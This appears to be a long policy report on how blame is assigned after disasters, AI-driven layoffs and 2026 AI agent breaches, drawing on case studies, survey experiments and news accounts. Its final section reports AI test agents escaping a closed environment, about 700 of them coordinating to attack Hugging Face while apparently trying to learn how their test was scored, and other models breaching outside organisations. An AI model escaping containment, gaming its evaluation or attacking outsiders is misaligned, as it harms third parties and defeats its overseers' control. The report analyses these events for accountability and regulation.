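The Royal Commission into National Natural Disaster Arrangements (2020) decided not to attribute blame, so it did not formally clear anyone. It concluded that burning to reduce fuel works best in the first one to four years after the burn, and that weather has the greatest influence on how a fire behaves. In the most extreme fires, the amount of fuel appears to make no material difference. Many members of the public had described burning as nearly a complete solution, but the commission wrote that it was not one.

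The politicians had a small point. The commission heard that unclear rules had sometimes caused unreasonable delays, and it asked governments to simplify approvals for clearing and burning. But the Greens had no ministers in New South Wales or in the federal government, and Barilaro's own coalition had run the state since 2011. Blaming the Greens was close to pure scapegoating, because they had far less power over the rules than the politicians accusing them, and more burning might not have stopped the fires.

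The accusation did not obviously hurt the Greens electorally. They went from one seat to four in the lower house in May 2022, though voters were also considering many other issues. The new Labor government legislated a target for lower emissions that year.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Warning | Worked with the hazard? | Main inquiry | Who received blame | What became of the warner | What changed |
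|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | General from campaigners, exact from a few engineers | Campaigners no, engineers yes | Presidential commission | Operators, utility, suppliers, regulator | Campaigners gained an audience, and Michelson gained a post | Training, emergency plans, a pause in licences |
| 2008 financial crisis | Fairly specific about derivatives and bankers' pay, undated | Born as a regulator, Rajan no | Commission created by Congress, with Born as a member | Banks and regulators, or housing policy according to Wallison | Born won an award, and Rajan later ran a central bank | Regulation of most private derivatives |
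| Challenger | Exact about the part, the failure and the cold | Yes | Presidential commission | Thiokol and NASA | Boisjoly lost his role and left | New joints and a 32-month halt |
| Katrina | Severe flooding, with the levees' faults identified afterwards | Studied it, but did not build the levees | Several, including one that van Heerden led for the state | The Corps, and officials at every level | LSU ended his contract and later paid him | Stronger flood defences |
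| Covid-19 | A bat coronavirus could cause a pandemic, undated | Yes | Congress, the health department and international panels | China, health officials, EcoHealth | EcoHealth lost federal funding for five years | Limits on dangerous virus research |
| Australian bushfires | Worse fire seasons, visible by 2020 | Mullins had fought fires, most campaigners had not | Royal commission | The commission named nobody, and politicians blamed environmentalists | The Greens later gained seats | Better national coordination, a climate law |

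Specific warnings did not protect the people who gave them. Boisjoly named the part that would fail, yet he fared worse than many nuclear critics who had warned only of accidents in general. He and van Heerden both had employers with something to lose, since Thiokol sold rockets to NASA and LSU wanted money for work with the Corps. A safety engineer at an AI company is in much the same position, and so is an evaluator whose income depends on that company's contracts. McDonald's case shows that outside help can reverse a punishment, though his reversal took a threat from Congress.

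Whether a warning was acted on often had little bearing on what happened to the person who gave it. NASA fixed the joint and Congress paid for the levees, but this did not restore the careers of the men who had identified the faults.

EcoHealth and the environmentalists both had some real connection to the hazard, which made the charge against them believable. This fits the finding by Rothschild and colleagues that a scapegoat has to look capable of causing the harm. A believable charge also helped the accusers in what political scientists call crisis exploitation, since arguments about burning took attention away from climate policy. In both cases the official documents supported a narrower criticism than the one politicians made in their speeches.

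### How famous cases mislead

These are some of the best-known warners of the past fifty years, and people rarely become well known for a warning that their employer accepted. Suppose 100 engineers report a serious fault, and their employers punish 10, reward 10 and ignore 80. If journalists write about 8 of those punished, 2 of those rewarded and 4 of those ignored, a reader of those 14 stories will conclude that employers punish 57% of warners, when the true figure is 10%. These numbers are invented, but the selection bias is real and could be large.

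Every case here also ends in a disaster. The cases leave out people whose warnings prevented one and people who warned of something that never happened, so they can't show how often warners are right. The even split between warners who gained, suffered and faced accusations comes from choosing two examples of each, so it doesn't show how common those outcomes are. Most of the disasters were sudden and physical. Only the financial crisis destroyed millions of jobs through the decisions of many separate firms, as an AI job shock would.

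A fairer sample would start from a list of disasters, whether or not anyone famous had predicted them. For example, researchers could take every serious chemical plant accident that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated over twenty years, search company records for earlier written warnings, and find out what had happened to each person who gave one five years later. They would also need records from plants that never had an accident, because otherwise they would miss the warnings that worked.

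## Whom people blame when jobs disappear

No accident board investigates layoffs, so people decide for themselves whether to blame automation, managers or foreign competition. Researchers have studied these judgments mostly in American manufacturing, and found that people whose jobs could be automated often opposed trade and immigration, while hardly anyone complained about automation. But most of this research was done before employers began citing AI as the reason for layoffs and AI developers began predicting them.

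### Foreigners before machines

In 2016 the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. Only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

Respondents also described their work, so researchers could match each job with Carl-Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate of how easily computers could take it over. Workers in more vulnerable jobs were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free trade agreements. The pattern held after allowing for education, income, party, nationalism and import competition in each person's industry. It also appeared among people in occupations with little foreign competition, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, which suggests that these workers weren't only reacting to trade threatening the same jobs as automation. A single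 survey can't prove that fear of automation caused the hostility, since people in vulnerable jobs may differ from others in ways that nobody measured.

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, cite an estimate that competition from China accounted for 10% of American manufacturing job losses in the 2000s, or nearly 20% with indirect effects. That is too little to justify blaming trade for most of the decline. The political scientist Diana Mutz argued in "(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss" (2021) that Americans blame trade for losses that economists attribute mainly to automation.

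Earlier work by Mutz and Edward Mansfield, *US vs. Them*, suggests one reason. Americans' opinions of outsourcing depended less on its economic effects than on what it implied about dealing with and depending on foreign firms and people. A robot in an Ohio factory doesn't raise that worry. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) find it puzzling that the public cares what is to blame, because a better safety net could help manufacturing workers whether automation or offshoring threatened their jobs.

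### One factory closure, six explanations

Di Tella and Rodrik tested whether the cause of a job loss matters. In the summer of 2018, they showed 5,685 Americans, recruited online, a news article about a garment factory. Most participants read that the factory was about to close, with 900 jobs at risk, and the researchers varied the reason its spokesman gave. A comparison group read about the factory's plans for the year, with no job losses. Everyone then chose whether the government should do nothing, help the workers with money or training, or restrict clothing imports.

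The table gives the share of participants who chose to restrict imports, after adjusting for their backgrounds and politics. The last two columns leave out people who only leaned towards Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump.

| Reason for the closure | Everyone | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure | 9% | 7% | 17% |
| Automation | 14% | 8% | 25% |
| Falling demand | 15% | 9% | 29% |
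| Management's mistakes | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| Outsourcing to France | 23% | 14% | 45% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia | 29% | 16% | 56% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia, with a mention of labour abuses | 29% | 19% | 50% |

Support for restricting imports was six points higher when the story named Cambodia instead of France, although the workers lost as much in both versions. The story about automation also increased support for restricting imports, even though it mentioned no foreigners. Some participants may have blamed foreigners anyway. But they could not choose to restrict automation, so limiting imports was the only available answer that might have kept the factory open.

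When managers' mistakes had caused the job losses, support for restricting imports barely rose. But these mistakes were the only cause that clearly increased support for helping the workers. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people did not want to reward bad managers, since import limits help employers as well as employees. If the same is true of AI, a public that blames layoffs on management should want to help the workers without helping the firm. The experiment measured support for government policies, so it measured blame only indirectly.

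In three experiments, Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, tried to correct people's view of what causes job losses by telling them about the threat of automation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that participants kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was a much greater risk to jobs. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), the information also did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption.

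One possible explanation is that people think automation is fair. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) gave Americans a story about automation. It made them more anxious about American jobs in general but did not make them more supportive of government intervention. They did not consider automation especially unfair to workers, and they thought firms were justified in automating. In terms of the path model, they agreed that the employer had acted on purpose but accepted its reasons.

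*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) surveyed workers in Spain and found that, on average, they saw new technology at work as a good thing. The minority who worried about it tended to want governments to slow it down, and there was little sign that they wanted more compensation. If AI makes more people worry about their jobs, advocates of slowing its development could gain more supporters than advocates of paying displaced workers.

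### When the employer supplies the reason

Before AI, firms that automated rarely publicized the jobs they no longer needed. Employers now often say they are cutting staff because of AI, and that explanation can change whom people blame.

Brutger and Guisinger (2021), in *Framing Layoffs*, studied this with almost 6,000 people in the United States and Canada in the summer of 2020. Participants read a report that General Motors (GM) was closing factories, based on real news coverage from 2018. When the report gave no outside reason, 41% said that GM's management had failed, 32% that government policies had failed, and 27% chose "other reasons". Other participants read the same report with one of four explanations added:

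| Explanation added | Change in share blaming GM | Change in share blaming the government |
|---|---|---|
| New tariffs had made steel and aluminium dearer | −18 points | +27 points |
| Lower tariffs had let in foreign competitors | −7 points | +16 points |
| The pandemic had reduced demand | −12 points | No effect |
| Buyers wanted different cars, and GM was moving into electric and self-driving ones | Slightly down, perhaps by chance | Not reported as a clear change |

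The two tariff explanations contradict each other, yet both shifted blame from GM to the government. Citing the pandemic reduced blame on GM without increasing blame on the government. The explanation closest to "AI now does this work" helped GM least, perhaps because the company seemed to have chosen its new technology. An employer that cites AI may therefore avoid less blame than one that cites tariffs. Nobody has repeated the experiment with AI as the reason, or with the AI's developer among those people could blame.

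The results also give a reason to distrust employers' explanations for layoffs. If almost any outside cause reduces blame, a company has an incentive to cite one whether or not it is true. The Challenger count records only the reasons employers give, so it cannot show how many workers would have kept their jobs without AI.

Even a single company can give different reasons for the same layoffs. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, it told staff in a memo that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the reason was the company's culture and not really AI, at least for the moment. Whether people blamed AI or management would probably have depended on which explanation they heard.

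### Young workers

Payroll records are better evidence than layoff announcements because they also show when companies hire fewer people. In a paper released in August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to compare jobs that AI could do easily with jobs it could not. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the exposed jobs had held steady or grown.

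AI is not the only possible cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which rules out explanations that affect all of a firm's staff equally, but a firm could still have decided that it had hired too many junior programmers in particular. The evidence is good enough to take a job shock among young workers seriously, though it does not establish one for the whole economy.

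Some of the blame for young programmers' difficulties has still gone to foreigners. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled workers from abroad. In his proclamation, he cited high unemployment among young computer science graduates and accused technology companies of laying off Americans while bringing in foreign workers. Foreign hiring may well affect some of these graduates, but he was blaming a familiar culprit for losses that others attribute to AI.

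### What people expected in 2026

Americans now see technology as a threat to jobs. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The increase was largest among 18- to 29-year-olds, from 62% to 75%. Only 5% of that age group expected AI to create jobs on balance.

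People can hold this view while expecting the economy to do well. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an online poll of more than 7,300 adults that October. Those who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 points, but those who doubted that AI would create more jobs outnumbered those who thought it would by about 30 points. People who expect growth without new jobs would probably not accept "the economy is weak" as an excuse for their own dismissal, and they might be angrier if they saw others getting richer.

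Berkowitz also cites an August poll in which more than a quarter of young adults said that they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. The question could produce that result even if few young adults had lost jobs to AI, because it also counts everyone who knows one of them. If 1% had lost a job to AI and each young adult knew the work history of 30 others, the chance that none of those 31 people had lost a job to AI would be 0.99^31, or about 73%, so about 27% would answer yes. Respondents may also be wrong about the cause, since dismissed workers often know only what their employer told them.

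Still, people who blame AI for a friend's dismissal can be angry about it even if AI wasn't the cause, and their belief may matter as much politically as the real reason the friend lost the job.

Mentioning AI may itself make people more worried about losing their jobs. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for Democrats, polled people about job loss within the next year. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports that 52% were concerned about this happening to them or a family member, but 56% were concerned about it happening "because of artificial intelligence (AI)". Job loss caused by AI is one kind of job loss, so the second figure would not be higher if people answered consistently. The difference is small, but it suggests that a politician who blames AI can make the fear slightly stronger.

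Only 26% of people trusted government and technology industry leaders who said that AI would not cause widespread job losses, while 67% did not. Advocates who warned of losses therefore have an advantage over anyone who denied them, at least until the public asks what else the advocates were doing.

### Who should pay

In its March 2026 online survey of 6,594 people, Blue Rose also asked who should bear the cost. Large majorities or pluralities answered against technology companies, partly because of how the questions were worded.

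| Choice offered | Result | Weakness of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies should not make "unlimited profits from AI" and should be "financially responsible" for the jobs it eliminates, or should profit as much as the free market allows | 55% to 24%, with 21% unsure | It joins a limit on profits to payment for lost jobs |
| Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if this limits companies' profits, or encourage innovation, even if companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US" | 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure | It assumes that the government must choose, and the second answer concedes the job losses |
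| Pay for a worker protection programme with a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, or with a tax on fortunes above $50 million | 49% to 27%, with 25% unsure | It offers no ordinary tax, no charge on employers and no way to reject the programme |

The first question has no accurate answer for someone who wants companies to pay for retraining but opposes any limit on profits. A fairer poll would ask about the two ideas separately and list the employer who dismissed the workers as another party that could pay.

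The direction of the results is more believable than their size. On the first question, 46% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 chose financial responsibility and 30% chose the free market, so it wasn't only Democrats who preferred financial responsibility. But people may want companies to pay because they think the firms that gain most can best afford it, not because they think those firms did wrong. They also preferred that the government create well-paid jobs (54%) rather than give people money directly (17%).

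Blue Rose's presentation includes a sample script for a political advertisement. The script claims that AI will eliminate 75% of American jobs within five years, far more than Amodei forecast, and promises a guaranteed job to anyone AI replaces. It casts large corporations and billionaires as the villains: "They work for the bots. We work for you." In the firm's tests of more than 1,000 videos, populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The firm advises Democrats, so it has reason to favor this finding, but the finding suggests that at least one party could gain support by blaming the companies after mass job losses.

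The script doesn't mention safety advocates, but they could still be attacked in the same terms, because "billionaires who profit from AI" fairly describes some of the movement's donors.

### How a job shock could turn on advocates

Critics could blame the advocates themselves for talking companies into the cuts. Executives do repeat forecasts. In the summer of 2025, about a month after Amodei's forecast, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in America. An employer who hears this from enough people may stop hiring junior staff before any software can do their work.

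But employers were considering replacing workers with AI before Amodei's forecast. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI could replace about 7,800 of the company's jobs over five years and that he would slow or pause hiring for such roles. The decline among young workers in the Stanford data also began more than two years before the forecast. Some companies that sell AI have been blunter than the advocates. Artisan, a start-up that sells automated sales agents, put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans."

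The charge therefore has some merit against Amodei, but almost none against the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement who sell nothing, because the statement did not mention jobs. In both cases, the employer could have kept the workers.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, came close to accusing Amodei of spreading panic. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He said Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said only Anthropic could build AI safely, that he wanted transparency rules for all developers, including Anthropic, and that he stood by his concern about entry-level jobs.

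Huang's interests are as obvious as Amodei's, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI systems run on. It was also unfair to call Amodei's forecast a prediction that everyone would lose their jobs. Still, a forecast that turns out to be wrong might frighten a student into abandoning a good career, and it would be reasonable to hold the forecaster partly responsible if he had overstated his evidence. Advocates can reduce this risk by saying which jobs they mean and how sure they are. Keeping quiet wouldn't reduce it much, since most of the public already expects job losses.

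The oldest accusation is that advocates cared about extinction instead of work. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and left out harms that AI companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers. After mass layoffs, a union leader could make the same complaint with better evidence.

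Advocates can reasonably reply that the letter itself asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and that Bengio also chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, whose 2024 interim version discussed risks to the labour market. In experiments with more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but not less concerned about immediate harms.

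This answers the charge about the public's attention, but it doesn't settle whether advocates spend enough of their own time and money on jobs. If a group meets a senator once a year and talks only about loss of control, workers may fairly object that it chose to neglect job losses. But the group would not have caused the layoffs, and blaming it for them would be scapegoating.

### When AI is the excuse

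All these charges assume that AI caused the job losses. Some economists and executives think many employers use AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway, which critics call AI washing. Altman said in February 2026 that some companies were doing this, but that some of the displacement was real. His company benefits if the public doubts that AI destroys jobs, but Frey, who has no such interest, has said much the same about recent announcements.

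Employers might prefer AI to other excuses for layoffs because blaming it doesn't anger the government and may please investors. In Brutger and Guisinger's experiment, blaming new tariffs helped GM most because participants held the government responsible. A real company that did this would risk angering the government. In April 2025, the White House called Amazon's reported plan to show customers the cost of tariffs a hostile act, and Amazon said it would not go ahead.

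If employers are using AI as an excuse, developers could be blamed for layoffs that were really due to decisions about interest rates, tariffs or overhiring. Amodei would be an especially convincing scapegoat because he said in advance that his industry would eliminate jobs. His forecast would also get undeserved credit. An advocate who treated every layoff attributed to AI as proof that she was right would be relying on the employer's excuse, and would look foolish if the company later hired people for the same work.

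Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. By May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was recruiting human agents again and admitted that the company's focus on cost had lowered the quality of its service. The assistant did answer customers, so Klarna had not simply invented a reason for needing fewer agents. A journalist who wants to know whether AI replaced workers should therefore check a year later who is doing their jobs.

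## How officials assigned blame after the AI breaches of 2026

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI admitted within about ten days that the agents were its own. Officials therefore knew early which company had run the system, whereas it can take a year to find out whether AI replaced a group of workers. Officials still disagreed about what had gone wrong. Most of the formal action that followed was against developers, although one federal investigation also extended to METR, a nonprofit that had examined the breach.

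### The breach

In July, OpenAI was testing two models with loosened safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but they reached the internet and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. They took tens of thousands of actions there before anyone noticed.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It said that an AI system had carried out the whole attack, and it suspected that a leading developer was behind it. OpenAI confirmed this on 21 July and said that the models had been trying to cheat on their task.

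METR published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In METR's view, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Anthropic also said at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests, and OpenAI said in September that its models had unexpectedly interacted with American government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

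### Four accounts of fault

Some people mainly blamed the model. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu said powerful AI systems "can go rogue". Andrea Miotti of ControlAI again called for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said its models were so capable and persistent that they had found their own way out. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was one of OpenAI's mildest critics, though he had the most reason to blame it. He thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing" that the attack had happened autonomously.

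Security specialists were more inclined to blame how OpenAI ran the test. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits thought OpenAI had failed to contain its models after switching off their safeguards. Jake Williams of the security advisory firm IANS Research suspected OpenAI had built its test environment badly, and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again.

A third view is that the government had left safety to voluntary promises. Helen Toner argued that developers had long expected an incident like this, and pointed out that no current policy would have required the companies to disclose it. Lieu also thought the government lacked clear authority to shut down a dangerous model. The Trump administration had intervened in June, however, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and OpenAI delayed the release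 of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. But those measures concerned public access to models, and the breach happened in an internal test.

The last account is that companies and advocates were using the breach for publicity. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, made the most careful version of this argument in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), which appeared in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security. She argued that OpenAI had described its own failure in a way that advertised its product, shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public, though she did not think it had staged the breach. OpenAI also enrolled Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, as a customer in a programme that gives selected organisations access to its models for cyber defence.

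Klonick borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, for criticism that promotes an industry's grandest claims by accepting them. She applies it to the open letters about extinction that AI executives signed. In her view, such warnings lead Congress to choose the wrong laws. A kill switch protects people from a machine that is too powerful, but she thinks the breach happened because a company disabled its safeguards and set up its test environment badly. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test models, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal tests. She also worries that a bad rule would be hard to replace, as the rule behind website cookie notices has been.

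She overstates the contrast with the Kill Switch Act, because the bill would also make large AI companies report safety incidents, the first item on her list. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue and to models whose training used at least $100 million of computing. Penalties would be up to $20 million a day.

Her article concludes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". That explains how the agents could get out, but not why about 700 of them joined an attack nobody had asked for. METR's findings came out four weeks after she wrote, so she could not have considered them. The later incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also make it less convincing that a single badly built test is the full explanation, though they fit her description of ordinary firms that cut corners.

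The accounts of the model and of the test are probably both right, but OpenAI is still at fault because it ran the test and could have secured it better. Toner's argument strengthens the case against the company, since a developer should prepare for an accident its industry has long expected.

In her article, Klonick criticises the way safety advocates talk about AI, but she concedes that after the breach they can "plausibly claim vindication", because researchers had warned for years that an agent could escape and attack someone outside, and enthusiasts had dismissed this as speculation.

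### Who is accused, and of what

The main American inquiries and lawsuits name developers as their targets.

| Who acted | When in 2026 | Target | Allegation or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats | August | OpenAI and Anthropic | Asked both companies to explain their agents' behaviour |
| Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican | September | OpenAI | Opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach |
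| Florida's attorney general | 28 September | OpenAI | Alleged inadequate safety measures and asked a court for a temporary injunction |
| A public interest law group | 29 September | OpenAI | Alleged an unfair business practice that threatens serious harm to the public |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirmed 30 September, first demands in October | OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | Investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices |
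| Attorneys general of eight states | October | OpenAI | Alleged violations of consumer protection law |

The number of states in the last row comes from Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. European officials have also requested information, and Australia has held a hearing.

Four of the six actions target OpenAI alone, even though Anthropic's models also breached outside organisations. Sam Altman said in September that the Hugging Face attack was still the most serious case of unexpected behaviour OpenAI had seen.

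Hugging Face brought none of these cases. Officials and campaigners turned to consumer protection law, which lets public authorities act without waiting for a victim to sue. But those authorities have to show harm, or a risk of harm, to consumers, and the clearest victim of the July breach was another technology company.

Some of the evidence came from the companies' own reviews. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general cited news that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents. A potential incident may turn out to be harmless, so the number is weak evidence of how often AI systems had caused damage. A company that searches its records thoroughly may find problems it can fix, but it also produces a count that a prosecutor can cite.

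### The FTC's investigation

The FTC enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the demands sought documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Engadget adds that they also covered some marketing materials and that the agency planned to question top executives. Such a demand is not a finding of fault, and when the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether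 it had found any violation.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told a Reuters event in September that he avoided treating AI tools as if they were people. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports these remarks as a sign that he thinks companies should be liable for harm their products cause.

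The tool comparison fits the July breach less well, because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people blamed a user much less when the AI had chosen the crime on its own. But OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it could not blame a customer for a careless instruction. OpenAI is therefore responsible under both Ferguson's principle and the path model.

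### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day before the FTC's investigation became public, President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. According to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026), the signers of a safety accord included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. Trump, who had called warnings about AI a hoax earlier that month, compared the accord to a constitution.

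The companies promised to set up safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and the creation of chemical weapons. They also agreed to call AI "superintelligence", the president's preferred word. According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary, and when reporters asked Trump whether they were binding, he said they were "morally" binding. Walker notes that the rules resembled what the companies were already doing.

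The accord contains no accusations, but it affects who is likely to be blamed if there is another breach. Officials could then say that a company had broken its word. Critics could reply that the government already knew about the July breach and still chose to rely on promises.

The administration has responded to those critics that existing laws are enough. Trump wrote that the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies would "rein things in if we have to". Ferguson had said in early September that there were easily enough laws to govern AI, according to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*. A senior FTC official said of the companies, "We're not telling them to stop."

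Existing laws may not be enough. In 2023, during the Biden administration, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page letter about its security practices, asking how it handled personal data and developed its models. The breach still happened three years later. The FTC's powers are best suited to punishing harmful practices after the fact, whereas an inspector could have looked at the test environment beforehand.

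Ferguson also joined a White House AI task force that Engadget says seems more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny commission criticised a regulator for putting licensing plants ahead of safety. Ferguson could face a similar conflict if the investigation threatens to slow the companies he is supposed to help.

### Is METR a suspect or a witness?

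News reports disagree about whether METR is a target of the FTC's investigation. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) says the agency is investigating the two developers and METR, which it calls "a prominent safety watchdog". NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* cites a Reuters report that the FTC was expected to examine METR. But Constantin cites a CBS News report that the agency planned to request information from METR, as it would from a witness.

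The FTC's spokesperson declined to name any organisation besides OpenAI and Anthropic, and the official statements in these reports contain no accusation against METR.

Three facts make it more likely that METR is a witness:

- The first demands went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News, relaying an Axios report, says that third-party organisations would receive theirs later. That description fits METR, though the report does not name it.
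- The law allows the FTC to demand documents from anyone who may have relevant material, including people it does not suspect of anything.
- The FTC's power to bring cases over unfair or deceptive practices generally covers organisations that carry on business for profit. A genuine nonprofit would be an unusual defendant.

METR also has evidence the agency would want. It studied what the agents wrote to each other, and it presumably knows what OpenAI let it see. ChannelNews describes METR as a group that AI companies commission to investigate their safety incidents. Officials can fairly ask who set the terms of that work and whether METR agreed to keep anything private. People could ask much the same questions of the evaluator in the invented hospital case.

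A senior FTC official told the New York Post that the investigation began before the Hugging Face incident, so METR's report on the breach can't have been the original reason for it. The agency may have added METR to the investigation later, or it may have been interested in METR's earlier tests of AI models.

A demand for information can still hurt a nonprofit that is only a witness, because it has to pay lawyers and search its records. In May 2025 Ferguson's FTC sent a similar demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised Elon Musk's social network X. A federal judge blocked it that August, after finding it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The case shows that courts can treat a request for documents as harmful, though there is no comparable evidence of retaliation against METR.

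METR investigated the breach after it happened, and nobody has shown that METR contributed to it. On the present evidence, officials would be scapegoating METR if they blamed it for the breach. They could still question its independence without scapegoating it, especially since developers may come to rely on outside evaluators to show that they have kept their promises.

### When a warning becomes evidence

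Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) quotes no official who says that AI executives' warnings led to the FTC's investigation, although mentioning the two together could give that impression. It describes how in September Amodei asked the industry to slow down and warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. ABC News and Keith also mention both the warnings and the investigation without saying that one caused the other.

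The FTC's investigation probably began before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, too early for Amodei's September warning to have prompted it. However, the same FTC official said that Ferguson had started the investigation "a few weeks ago", and by 30 September the announcement was ten weeks old. If "a few weeks" was accurate, the investigation began after the breach, and the September warnings could have played a part. The agency also has a reason to prefer the earlier date, since it makes the FTC look alert. But it told CBS News that the investigation began in the summer, and The Indian Express reports that early steps came before the July announcement.

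Older warnings could have influenced Ferguson, but probably not because he believed them. Walker reports that he accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat", meaning rules that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. The evidence that warnings caused the investigation is therefore weak. They are much more likely to affect the questions executives have to answer. Executives have described the dangers their products may pose to Americans more vividly than most people, and ChannelNews, quoting the New York Post, reports that the FTC wants them to testify about those dangers.

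An invented example shows how a lawyer could use a warning. In May the chief executive of an AI company tells a conference that agents like his may ignore their instructions. In June the company says on its website that its new agent "works safely without supervision". In July the agent deletes a customer's files.

The speech could help the FTC argue that the company's practice was unfair, because it suggests the company knew injury was likely. It could also help show deception, because it contradicts the website. If the chief executive replies that he was exaggerating, the company may have broken the law in another way, by misleading the public about what its product can do. A professor who gave the same speech would face none of these arguments, because she sold nothing and made no promise to a customer.

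Real warnings are usually weaker evidence than this one. Amodei was describing what AI in general might do within a year, while the FTC would have to prove something about a particular company's practices. American law also strongly protects people who ask the government for regulation, so a request for new rules would be a poor basis for a case even if the company stood to gain from them.

In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Such a letter, like Robbie Miller's email to Uber's executives, makes it harder for managers to claim later that nobody told them about a danger. It is evidence mainly against the employer, though critics can still ask signatories why they kept building the systems. Employees who resign over the danger, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic, avoid that objection.

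If lawyers use warnings in this way, some executives will probably say less in public. That could protect them in court, but it would leave the public less informed and the product no safer. Regulators could reduce the problem by counting an early, specific warning in a company's favour if the company also acted on it.

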